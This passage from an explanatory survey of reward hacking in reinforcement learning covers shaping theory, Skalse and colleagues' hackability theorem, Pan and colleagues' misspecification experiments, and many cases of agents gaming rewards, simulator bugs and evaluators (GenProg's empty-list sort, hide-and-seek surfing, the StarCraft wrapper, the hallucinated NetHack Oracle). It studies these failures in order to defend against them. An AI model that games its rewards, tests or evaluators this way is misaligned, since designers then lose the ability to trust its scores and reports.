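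Klassen also gives a proof that considers one decision at a time. Potential-based shaping lowers the value of every action available in state $s$ by the same number, $\Phi(s)$, so the ranking of those actions does not change. The shift is the same for every policy, not just the best one. A policy that is nearly optimal under the shaped reward is therefore nearly optimal under the original reward too, which matters because training rarely finds the exact optimum.

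Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any bonus of another form can change the best policy in some environment unless the designer knows more about that environment. They traced known shaping failures to such bonuses.

The StarCraft reward is easy to rewrite in this way. The potential could be minus the sum of the enemy's hit points and shield points. The agents would then get a bonus for damage and a penalty of about the same size for regeneration, so repeating the cycle would gain them nothing. But they would still need a separate reward for winning, because potential-based shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal. This problem is worse in CoastRunners, where the game's score was the entire reward. Turning the targets into potential differences would remove the gain from circling, but the boat would also need a reward for finishing the race.

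Time limits create another gap. If an episode stops mid-task, the leftover term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ may not be zero, and an agent can gain by ending in a high-potential state. The Lego arm's episodes always stopped after 150 steps, so a designer who shaped its reward with potentials would have had to allow for this.

The guarantee also doesn't mean that the shaping will help. The ideal potential for a state is the highest return available from it, which would make learning easy. A designer who already knew those returns wouldn't need to train an agent, so in practice designers estimate them. In one example in Klassen's slides, an agent crosses a grid, each step gives a reward of -1, and a move goes as intended 80% of the time. The potential is minus a rough estimate of the number of steps left, calculated by dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8.

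Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the benefit also depends on the agent's initial estimates of how good its actions are, and on the task's other rewards. Adding a constant $c$ to every potential changes each bonus by $(\gamma - 1)c$. This does not change which policy is best, but it can change what an untrained agent tries first, and Müller and Kudenko use such a shift to make shaping more effective. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares the two kinds of shaping on a humanoid robot and finds that potentials speed up learning only marginally, but make the results much less sensitive to the size of the bonuses. This may matter more than speed to an engineer who would otherwise tune those sizes by hand.

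### Outcomes described too loosely

A reward without bonuses for intermediate steps can still be wrong if it describes the final result incompletely. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs had the program-repair system GenProg work on a sorting program, using tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg's patch made the program always return an empty list. Lehman and colleagues report that the patch passed the tests, since an empty list contains nothing out of order.

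A sorting program must output exactly the numbers it was given, with each number no larger than the next. The tests checked only the order. A human programmer would never think of throwing the numbers away, so the requirement to keep them probably seemed too obvious to write down. But an empty list passed the tests, and an evolutionary search can reach that result with a much smaller change than a real repair would need.

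In another project, the experimenters wanted to prevent candidate programs from computing forever, so the fitness function limited how much processor time each one could use. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which do no computation and so never reach the limit. The experimenters wanted programs that finish, but the limit only required them to use little processor time. A limit on elapsed time would have ruled out both endless computation and endless sleep.

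In both cases the test ran as written and gave accurate results, unlike in the case where a candidate deleted the test's target files. Lehman and colleagues say that changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviours eventually produced properly repaired programs.

Loose descriptions are also common in engineering design, where experts have requirements they never think to state. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolved lens system that scored twice as well as designs from another optimisation method. It met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. In a geophysics project, an evolutionary algorithm inferred the structure of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. Its solutions scored very well on a standard criterion, but an expert said nobody with any experience of seismic data could accept them, because they showed chaotic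 piles of polyhedral rocks. Peter Krcah bred virtual creatures to jump but scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that never moved.

A designer can catch some of these faults before training by scoring a few worthless answers by hand, such as an empty list, a program that does nothing or a creature that stands still. This only works for worthless answers that somebody thinks of, and probably nobody would have thought of a 20-metre lens.

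### Proxies that part from the goal under pressure

Some measures pass such checks because they do track the goal for a while. In the dungeon game NetHack, the player must bring an amulet from the bottom of a maze to the surface. Winning is easy to check, but an untrained agent wins so rarely that it learns nothing from a reward for winning alone. Researchers therefore usually train agents on the game's score, which goes up when the player kills monsters, collects gold or goes deeper. For a beginner, these are all signs of progress. However, Dharna and colleagues report that many of the high-scoring agents in a 2021 NetHack competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly, which earned them plenty of points but brought them no closer to the amulet.

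Peter Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red, a long adventure game in which tens of thousands of actions can pass before anything important happens. To encourage exploration, he rewarded the agent for seeing new things. The program stored shrunken copies of the screens the agent had seen and gave a reward when the current screen differed enough from all of them. This proxy for exploration began to fail when the agent reached a new place.

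At first this worked well, and the agent quickly left the room where the game begins. Once outside, it stopped exploring and stayed in one part of the starting town, where the water and flowers were animated and people walked about. Their movements kept combining into screens that the program counted as new, so the agent could earn a steady reward without going anywhere. Whidden fixed this by raising the threshold for how different a screen had to be to count as new. The animations no longer earned repeated rewards, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

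Researchers call this the "noisy TV" problem, after an agent rewarded for novelty that gets stuck in front of a screen full of static. Dharna and colleagues point out that the trap required the combination of a reward for novelty, random animation, and an agent that saw raw pixels. An agent told only that flowers were present would not have found them endlessly new. The fault could therefore be placed in the reward, the environment or the observations, and Whidden's repair is the main reason to place it in the reward. Changing the observations might not have solved the problem, since an agent could look for another source of novelty in whatever it was given.

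### Nine faulty rewards and more capable agents

Stories like these can't show how often a proxy fails, or whether a better learner would make the failure worse. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied the second question by deliberately building faulty rewards, training agents on each one, and measuring those agents on a "true" reward they never saw.

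The experiments used four environments. In a traffic simulator, the agent sets the acceleration of some of the cars while the rest follow a model of human driving. In a pandemic simulator based on data from Austin, Texas, the agent raises, lowers or keeps the level of social distancing each day. In the Atari game Riverraid, it flies a plane, and in a medical simulator, it gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes every five minutes.

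Pan and colleagues sorted their nine proxies into three kinds. A misweighted proxy includes the right goals but gives them the wrong relative importance. A proxy with an ontological error uses a different quantity to represent the same concept, such as average speed instead of commuting time. A proxy with a scope error measures the right thing over too small an area or period, as when a city monitors traffic only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto side streets. The table shows how the true reward changed as the models grew.

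| Environment | Kind of error | Fault in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Misweighting | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | |
| Traffic | Misweighting | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Ontological | Average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Scope | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
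| Pandemic | Misweighting | Too little weight on health | No | |
| Pandemic | Ontological | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Misweighting | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | |
| Riverraid | Ontological | Penalty for shooting | No | |
| Insulin | Ontological | Health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly. It fell in one of the four misweighting cases and three of the four cases of ontological error. This might mean that getting the weights slightly wrong is safer than measuring the wrong quantity, but nine hand-made examples are too few to be sure.

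The clearest example is the highway merge, where cars from a ramp join a busier road. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Small models let the cars merge, which slows the other traffic slightly. Larger models learn to stop the cars on the ramp. The cars already on the highway far outnumber them and no longer have to slow down, so the average speed rises. But the average commute gets much longer, because some cars never leave the ramp.

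Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change in behaviour a phase transition. Phase transitions are a problem for monitoring a system by watching trends, because they are hard to predict from the results with smaller models.

Model size varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. Since a larger model isn't always a more capable agent, Pan and colleagues also varied capability in other ways. When they let the traffic agent choose its acceleration more precisely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. More testing for infections gave the pandemic agent better information and slightly lowered its true reward. In Riverraid, the misweighted proxy did no harm as the models grew, but longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. A "No" in the table therefore means that the proxy did no harm as the models grew, but it could still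 do harm when capability increases in other ways.

A proxy can be exploited even when it correlates with the true reward. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 runs of each policy they examined. It was clearly positive in most cases, even where the agent exploited the proxy, and was negative only in the merge task that used average speed as the proxy. A designer who finds that a proxy tracks the goal on ordinary behaviour has therefore learned rather little about what will happen after training.

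Some of the failures depend on what Pan and colleagues chose as the true reward. In the insulin case, the proxy is the patient's health risk and the true reward is the expected cost of treatment for a patient who can't afford much. Larger models reduced the risk but used more insulin, and at $0.32 a unit the extra insulin cost more than it saved in emergency visits at $1,350 each. Many patients would call that a success. The merge case depends much less on this choice, since hardly anyone would want a road system that strands drivers on a ramp.

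These 2022 results come from small networks that learned a single task. They show that a more capable agent can do worse on a fixed reward, but not how often this happens in general. Four years later, Dharna and colleagues argue that models trained on internet-scale data have not solved the problem and can make it worse. Their evidence is a collection of cases rather than a controlled comparison of small and large models, so it supports the general direction of the earlier finding but doesn't test the sudden drops.

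### How far rewriting the reward can go

After any of these failures, it is natural to write a better formula. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether a formula could ever be good enough to optimise without risk. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that they rank in opposite orders:

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

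Here $J$ is the expected return. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward, though it may leave it unchanged.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. The owner prefers the opposite, so the pair of rewards is hackable. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable as long as the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms. Whenever the proxy then ranks one set above another, the owner either agrees or values the two equally.

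That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. One policy might toss a coin and clean the attic only on heads, while another always cleans the kitchen. On average, the first earns 0.5 from the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner. The second is worth 1 to the owner but earns nothing from the proxy, so the policy that is worth less to the owner earns more from the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. Over all stochastic policies, meaning policies that may choose their actions at random, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank all policies in the same order. They mention only the first case in their abstract. A constant reward is useless for training, so the only safe proxy is one that ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward.

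The reason is that expected return is linear. It is a sum over states and actions, in which each reward is multiplied by how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,\mathcal{F}^{\pi}(s,a)$$

We can picture each policy as a point on a map, with these visit counts $\mathcal{F}^{\pi}$ as its coordinates. Policies with equal return lie on straight, parallel lines, like the contours of an evenly sloping hillside. The proxy and the true reward each have their own set of lines. If the two sets cross at an angle, there is always some direction that leads uphill on the proxy and downhill on the true reward. Such a direction exists unless both hills slope the same way or one of them is flat.

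Potential-based shaping falls within this narrow exception. It changes every policy's return by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. It can therefore be safe in every environment, but it can't correct a wrong reward.

Considering only good policies doesn't help. Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds for the set of all policies whose return is within any fixed distance of the best, and for the set of all almost deterministic policies. Any set that covers some area of the map, however small, contains pairs of policies that the two rewards rank in opposite order.

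The exception is a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic policies in an environment with finitely many states and actions. The map then contains only scattered points. We can adjust the true reward slightly, stopping as soon as two policies become equal in value. The new reward differs from the true one but never reverses its ranking of two policies, so it is a useful unhackable proxy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found a small gap in the theorem that such a proxy always exists. The theorem needs the extra condition that the points do not all lie on a single line, because otherwise any adjustment that makes two policies equal makes them all equal, and the proxy is constant.

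This exception is less useful to engineers than it sounds. Many learning algorithms adjust the probabilities of actions continuously, so they search a set with area, which the exception does not cover. Even for a finite set, the theorem only guarantees that a safe proxy exists, and finding it can depend on fine details of the true reward. Suppose a robot cleans fixed sets of rooms, and its proxy counts each room as 1. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, this proxy is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone, while the owner prefers the reverse.

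This means that repairing a formula can remove a known exploit, and successive repairs may remove many, but no formula is guaranteed safe over all stochastic policies unless it ranks them exactly as the designer would. Training won't necessarily find the remaining disagreements. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", partly because it counts policies that score badly on the proxy but would be wonderful in reality. For example, a reward for washing dishes would undervalue solving climate change, but this does no harm because a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change by accident. They also say that developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice, although they were writing in 2022.

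Since a better formula can't give a guarantee, Skalse and colleagues suggest limiting the policies an agent can choose from, or limiting how hard it optimises the proxy. For rewards learned from human feedback, they recommend training the policy in a safe, controlled setting and checking what it does before deploying it.

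## Environment and simulator bugs

A reward that ranks every outcome as the designer would can still produce useless behaviour, because the environment may offer a route to the rewarded outcome that shouldn't exist. Sims's twitching swimmers, for example, were rewarded for speed, which is a fair measure of swimming.

The documented faults fall into six kinds: numerical errors in simulated physics, faulty collision handling, arithmetic overflow, game engine bugs, gaps between a game and the software that connects agents to it, and errors in neural network simulators learned from data.

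### How a rare fault becomes a strategy

Programmers mostly test a simulator on ordinary behaviour, so a fault that appears only in unusual situations can survive for years. An optimiser tries a huge number of behaviours, many of them unusual, and does more of whatever scores well.

In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) evolved neural networks to play Atari games, using an algorithm simple enough to show how this happens. In each generation, their program makes 798 copies of the current network, alters each copy at random, and has each one play a single game. It then ranks the copies by score and builds the next network from a weighted average of the top 50, with the best copy getting about 8% of the weight.

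Suppose one copy accidentally triggers a bug that is worth a huge number of points. That copy ranks first, and the next network moves towards it. More of the next 798 copies then trigger the bug and take up more of the top 50. If this continues for enough generations, an accident that happened once in thousands of games becomes the network's normal way of playing. Reinforcement learning can do the same without a population, by making the actions that preceded an unusually high return more likely.

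Sims (1994) warned in *Evolving Virtual Creatures* that simulation bugs "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures". "Inevitably" is too strong, since a search can end before it finds a bug. But researchers use simulators because they run faster than real time, as Lehman and colleagues point out, and that speed also gives the search more chances to find one.

### Numerical error and fast twitching

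A physics simulator calculates each object's position and speed in short time steps rather than continuously. Lehman and colleagues report that Sims's simulator first used Euler's method, which treats speed and acceleration as constant during each step. The method's errors can build up when something moves quickly.

A weight on a spring shows why. Let $x$ be its distance from the resting position, $v$ its velocity, and $\omega$ (omega) a number that measures how fast it oscillates. The spring gives it an acceleration of $-\omega^2 x$, so Euler's method calculates the next step as

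$$x_{n+1} = x_n + h v_n, \qquad v_{n+1} = v_n - h\omega^2 x_n$$

For each unit of mass, the energy is $E = \tfrac{1}{2}v^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\omega^2x^2$. On a real spring without friction, this never changes. When we put the new position and velocity into the formula, the two terms containing $xv$ cancel and leave

$$E_{n+1} = (1 + \omega^2h^2)\,E_n$$

Every step therefore creates energy. With a step of 0.01 seconds and $\omega = 10$, or about 1.6 oscillations a second, the energy grows by a factor of 1.01 per step and reaches about 2.7 times its starting value after 100 steps. With $\omega = 50$, or about eight oscillations a second, it grows by a factor of 1.25 per step, so oscillating five times as fast makes the gain per step 25 times as large.

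| Speed of oscillation | Energy after 1 second, step of 0.01 s | Energy after 1 second, step of 0.001 s |
|---|---|---|
| ω = 1 | 1.01 times | 1.001 times |
| ω = 10 | 2.7 times | 1.1 times |
| ω = 50 | about 5 billion times | 12 times |

The same pattern explains why Sims's swimming creatures twitched, although a creature is more complicated than a spring because its muscles add energy and the water takes energy away. A slow, broad stroke gains almost no energy from the error, while a fast twitch can gain more than it loses to the water. The creatures twitched small body parts, which are probably the easiest to move quickly.

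### Collisions that create energy

Unlike real solid objects, simulated ones can overlap between one step and the next. The simulator then has to detect the overlap and push the objects apart. If the push adds more energy than the collision brought in, a creature can gain energy by colliding.

When Sims evolved creatures to jump, some knocked the corners of two of their own body parts together in a way that triggered an error in the collision code. The error threw them into the air.

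Nick Cheney and colleagues had a similar problem with soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used larger time steps for robots with fewer cells, which it treated as more stable. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. With such large steps, their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision and pushed them back up, so the robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground.

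The heuristic was reasonable for robots designed for another purpose. Here, though, evolution controlled the shape of the body, and the body determined how accurate the physics was, so selecting for speed also selected for inaccurate physics. The team increased the damping on ground contact, raised the minimum robot size, and changed how the simulator calculated its time step.

### Numbers too large to store

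In 1997 Robert Feldt used evolution to design software that brakes an aircraft as it lands on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the pressure on the drums. A good program stops the aircraft quickly without putting too much stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot.

Feldt expected evolution to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect programs almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He could not find a bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. Some programs created a force too large for the computer to store, and the stored number rolled over to zero, as an old car's odometer does after its highest reading. The simulator then recorded no force and gave the program a perfect score for low stress, although such a force would have been disastrous in reality.

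Limits on memory can have a similar effect. At the University of Texas at Austin in 1997, students entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One evolved program won many games by making a move extremely far away. Its opponents expanded their representation of the board to include that move, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit.

### Bugs in game engines

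In the video game NERO, robots evolved while people played. Players put up walls to teach their robots to walk around obstacles, but the robots evolved a wiggle that let them walk up the walls. The wiggle exploited a little-known bug in Torque, the game's engine. After the developers blocked the exploit, the robots walked around the walls.

The networks that Chrabaszcz and colleagues evolved found two exploits in the Atari game Q\*bert, in which a character hops around a pyramid of platforms. One was to lure an enemy over the edge. According to Krakovna's quiz, this works because it earns an extra life, but Lehman and colleagues, who include Chrabaszcz and Hutter, write that the game fails to count the character's fall as a lost life. Only the second explanation involves a bug, which Lehman and colleagues say was already known.

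The other exploit used a bug that nobody seems to have known about, including the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version. If the agent completes the first level in a particular sequence, the game doesn't move on to the next. The platforms blink, and the agent collects points as it hops around, apparently at random. The score counter only goes up to 99,999, so it rolled over many times before the game reached its time limit. Lehman and colleagues report that the exploit raised the record from around 24,000 points to nearly a million.

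The published scores show that this exploit was unreliable. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained three networks on Q\*bert with this algorithm and tested each in 30 games. After the full training time, two of them averaged about 16,700 and 5,100 points. The third averaged 263,242 with a standard deviation of 433,050, roughly what we would expect if about a quarter of its games reached nearly a million points and the rest scored very little. An exploit can therefore account for most of a network's average score even if it fails in most games.

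### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with boxes, ramps and walls. The agents could grab objects and lock them in place. For the first 96 of each game's 240 steps, the seekers had to stay still and neither team earned anything. At each step after that, the hiders earned 1 if no seeker could see any of them and lost 1 otherwise, while the seekers got the opposite.

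Early versions of the playground had no edge, and hiders learned to pick up something to hide behind and run away from the seekers for ever. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders always won this way, while Packt Hub, a technology news site, calls the behaviour rare. The team enclosed the playground with walls and added a penalty of 10 for going too far outside an 18-metre square.

The teams then developed strategies and counter-strategies. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders were building shelters from boxes. About 75 million episodes later, the seekers were using ramps to get over the walls, and after another 10 million, the hiders were locking the ramps at the edge of the playground. Baker and colleagues expected no further strategies, but by 380 million episodes the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box from the ramp, and "surf" to the shelter.

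Surfing was possible because agents moved by applying a force to their own bodies, even when they weren't touching the ground. If an agent stood on a box and held it, the force moved the box too. This flaw was in the environment from the start, but the seekers probably didn't discover it earlier because they had easier ways to win until the hiders locked the ramps.

The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before building their shelter, but teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time, and the hiders' average reward kept falling.

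The agents also exploited how the simulator handled contact between objects. Dharna and colleagues describe hiders pushing a ramp into a corner at exactly the right angle, so that it passed through the wall and the seekers could no longer use it. Packt Hub reports that seekers could launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, said that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine.

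### Gaps between the wrapper and the game

Researchers who train agents on a commercial game need a wrapper, a program that passes information from the game to the agents and the agents' commands back to the game. Even when the wrapper and the game each work as intended, the way they interact can leave a loophole.

In early experiments with the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, the researchers saw rewards rising and assumed that the agents were learning to fight. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues that when the researchers looked at the behaviour, they saw the agents running out of the area in which the wrapper controlled them. StarCraft II's built-in AI, which plays fairly well, then took over the agents' units and fought the battle for them.

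The reward was reasonable, and the army did win its battles. The reward curve looked the same as it would have if the agents had learned to fight, so the researchers could discover the problem only by watching the battles. They changed the rules at the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer take over.

### Simulators learned from data

The simulators described so far were programs that people wrote. A designer can also train a neural network, called a world model, to imitate an environment, and then train an agent inside the model, which often takes fewer resources.

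In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) tried this with a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters across a room throw fireballs at the player. The reward is the number of steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and the task counts as solved at an average of 750 steps. They recorded 10,000 games played with random actions. From these, one network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the next frame and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this imitation of the game.

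In Ha and Schmidhuber's first experiments, the controller found ways to move that stopped the monsters from firing. When a fireball started to form, the controller could move in a way that made it disappear. Neither trick works in the real game. The world model had learned only from random play, so its predictions were unreliable in situations that random play rarely reaches. The controller could also read the model's hidden state, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

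"World Models" made the flaws in its imitation of a game harder for controllers to exploit by adding randomness. The world model predicts a range of possible next frames and picks one, and a setting called the temperature controls how random that choice is. The table shows how long controllers survived on average in the imitation and in the real game.

| Temperature | Steps survived in the imitation | Steps survived in the real game |
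|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, where the imitation was least random, its monsters never fired. The controller scored nearly the maximum there, but in the real game it did slightly worse than a player that moves at random, which survives about 210 steps. At 1.15, it beat the public leaderboard's best score of 820. At 1.30, the imitation was so unpredictable that the controller learned less. Ha and Schmidhuber could only find the best temperature by testing controllers in the real game, so adding randomness to the imitation did not remove the need for the real game.

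### What the mathematics guarantees

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines whether a simulator can be wrong without being exploitable. It applies Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackable rewards to the rules for how actions change the state. A simulator is exploitable if, with the reward held fixed, it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from reality. Skalse and colleagues' proof doesn't carry over because the return is linear in the reward but not in the transition probabilities.

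The 2026 paper uses a different argument, based on small changes to a policy's action probabilities. If some change raises the return in the simulator but lowers it in reality, the policies before and after it form an exploitable pair. If no such change exists for any policy, the two returns always rise and fall together, and the simulator ranks all policies correctly. So a simulator is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly, or unless all policies have the same return in either the simulator or reality.

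The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that every state is reachable, and that the discount factor is below 1. The set of policies must also include a region in which every action probability can vary a little. The result still holds for nearly optimal policies and for nearly deterministic ones. The paper leaves partly observed environments to future work, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the Doom experiment.

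Its title slightly overstates the theorem, since a simulator with somewhat wrong physics is safe if it still ranks all policies correctly. Limiting the agent to a finite list of policies helps less with simulators than with rewards. A useful unhackable proxy reward exists for almost any such list, but the paper gives a counterexample showing that an imperfect but safe simulator may not exist.

These theorems count even tiny reversals. The paper therefore also asks when reversals larger than some tolerance $\varepsilon$ are impossible. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. Let $\delta$ be the largest share of probability that the simulator assigns to wrong next states, over all states and actions. The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly how many steps ahead the agent plans. No reversal can be larger than $\varepsilon$ on both sides as long as this horizon is at most

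$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, the safe horizon is 11 steps if the simulator is at most 1% wrong and 101 steps if it is at most 0.01% wrong. Planning about ten times as far ahead therefore requires a simulator about a hundred times as accurate.

Because $\delta$ measures the worst error anywhere, the formula guarantees little when a simulator has an ordinary bug. A simulator might be perfect except for one collision that always has the wrong result. Its $\delta$ is then 1, and the safe horizon shrinks to $1 + \varepsilon$, or two steps in this example. The formula is more useful for a learned simulator whose errors are small and spread out, though a designer would need to know how large the worst error is.

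As with rewards, training may not find a reversal. But the theorem shows that a simulator can be fairly accurate and still be unsafe to optimise against.

### Bugs and false assumptions

Several of these faults were not bugs in the usual sense. The movement force in hide-and-seek worked as programmed, and so, as far as anyone reports, did StarCraft's built-in AI. This supports the view of Krakovna and colleagues that the real fault is the designer's false assumption. Baker and colleagues evidently assumed that agents would move only by pushing against the ground, and Cheney and colleagues evidently assumed that a robot's shape would not make its simulated physics less accurate.

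This view is most useful for systems that act in the real world, where there is no simulator to debug but designers still make assumptions. It is less useful for finding a particular fault, because designers can't check assumptions they haven't thought of. It also doesn't separate faults in the environment from faults in the reward, since a bad reward rests on a false assumption too. Krakovna and colleagues ask whether researchers could instead build agents that correct a designer's mistaken assumptions, but leave the question open.

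### Repairs that close one hole

Patching the bug is the usual repair and is often enough. After Sims fixed his simulator, his creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

But a patch fixes only the fault that someone has noticed. William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. They supplied a well-tested model of the forces between atoms, and his evolutionary algorithm put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched the model to prevent this. The next search again produced excellent results, but these broke a different law of physics, and the physicists ended the collaboration. The hide-and-seek agents also went on to exploit the contact physics after the team had stopped them from running away.

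### Repairs that cover a class

Using a smaller time step reduces a whole class of numerical errors. In the spring example, cutting the step to a tenth reduces the energy gained in one second at $\omega = 10$ from 170% to about 10%. But it requires ten times as many steps, and at $\omega = 50$ the energy still grows twelvefold, so a creature would still benefit from twitching if it could twitch fast enough.

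Changing the formula works better than using a smaller step. If the simulator updates the velocity first and then uses the new velocity to update the position, the spring's energy fluctuates but doesn't build up, provided that $\omega h$ is less than 2. At $\omega = 50$ and a step of 0.01 seconds, the highest energy is at most about 1.7 times the lowest. This takes no more computation than Euler's method. The new formula would not have helped Feldt, whose problem was overflow.

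Checks on conserved quantities could catch a wider range of faults. A program can add up the energy that a creature's muscles supply, subtract what it loses to friction and drag, and reject any creature that ends up with more energy than the remainder. Such a check should catch Sims's swimmers, his jumpers and Cheney's vibrating robots, even if nobody knows which part of the simulator is wrong. It wouldn't catch Sims's falling creatures, because falling obeys the laws of physics. It would also be hard to apply to hide-and-seek, where agents get energy from an artificial force even when they move normally. None of the researchers in these cases reports using such a check, so the argument for it is based on physics.

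Designers can also randomise the physics, for example by varying friction or masses between episodes. An exploit that depends on an exact value should fail more often as a result. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls this a standard approach for moving a controller from a simulator to the real world. The Doom experiment is good evidence that randomness can help, since raising the temperature from 0.10 to 1.15 increased survival in the real game from 193 steps to 1,092.

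Randomisation only protects against bugs that depend on the features it varies. Baker and colleagues randomised the rooms, objects and team sizes, but the movement force always worked the same way, so surfing still worked. An exploit can also survive randomisation if it usually fails but earns an extremely high score when it works. Chrabaszcz and colleagues began every Q\*bert game with a random delay of up to 30 steps, and the blinking-platform bug still gave one network by far the highest average score.

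Two further repairs apply to learned simulators. Ha and Schmidhuber suggest running the trained controller in the real environment, adding what happens there to the data, and retraining the world model. This corrects the model in the situations that the controller seeks out, but they needed only one round for their tasks, so they did not show how well repeated rounds work. Another method, MOReL, makes the simulator pessimistic. Wherever the learned model is too uncertain, the simulator sends the agent to a state that it can't leave, which discourages the agent from seeking out unfamiliar situations. This doesn't help where the model is wrong but its estimated uncertainty is low.

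Finally, a designer can test the trained agent in a second simulator written by other people. In the Doom experiment, the second simulator was the real game. The controller survived 2,086 steps in the simulator it was trained in but 193 in the real game, so it was clearly exploiting something, and the designers could see this before they knew what it was. The test works less well if the two simulators share a flaw. If both use Euler's method with the same time step, twitching will work in both. A second version of hide-and-seek that copied the movement force would also have let the seekers surf.

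## Manipulated evaluators and sensors

A task with a sensible reward and an accurate simulator can still go wrong if the evaluator misjudges whether the rewarded outcome happened.

Researchers often conflate three failures of this kind. In the first, the rule a detector applies can be wrong, so that it misreads certain states and the agent scores by reaching them. In the second, the rule is right, but the agent's behaviour gives the evaluator a misleading view. In the third, the agent alters the evaluator itself or the data it relies on. Altered evaluators are the easiest to recognise because they keep giving wrong scores to later agents. The first two failures are harder to tell apart, and some cases could be classified as either.

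### Misread states

Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that Klissarov and colleagues trained in 2024 to find the Oracle, a character located somewhere between levels 4 and 9 of the NetHack dungeon. Reaching the Oracle takes fighting, route-finding and careful use of supplies, and earlier methods had often failed. Klissarov's team added rewards based on a language model's judgments of what looks like progress in the game. The agent appeared to succeed in 40% of its attempts, an unprecedented rate.

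The team examined the agent's games and found that it stayed on the first level, where it hunted for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate it. Eating the mold makes the player's character hallucinate, and the game then draws every monster as a different, randomly chosen monster at each step. Often one of them eventually looked like the Oracle. The success check only tested whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the agent, so it recorded a success.

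Hallucination is a normal part of NetHack, so the game was working as intended. The mistake was treating a symbol on the screen as proof of who was there. Checking the dungeon level as well would have caught this, since the Oracle is never on level 1, but Dharna and colleagues report no repair. Klissarov's team suspected that earlier methods had missed the loophole because they explored less effectively. If so, a detector that passes tests with weak agents can still fail with a stronger one.

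A similar mistake held back an OpenAI project that trained agents to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools. The team first trained a model to imitate human players in online videos, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for obtaining useful items. A glitch in the game can make an item appear in the player's inventory before the player has crafted it. The item is useless and the game doesn't count it as crafted, but the reward function counted it as obtained.

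The agent collected the reward for a crafting table this way. Without a real table it couldn't make even a wooden pickaxe, and everything later in the game depends on tools. The researchers thought this was the main reason the agent failed to progress. The glitch is also an environment bug, so an engineer could repair either the game or the detector.

Dharna and colleagues report neither repair, but they report that the problem disappeared when they started from a different model that had trained further on the first few minutes of human games, in which players often make tables and simple tools correctly. An agent that already crafts properly goes on to earn larger rewards for mining, and it would lose those rewards if it made a fake table. Exploiting the detector was therefore no longer worthwhile, even though the fault remained.

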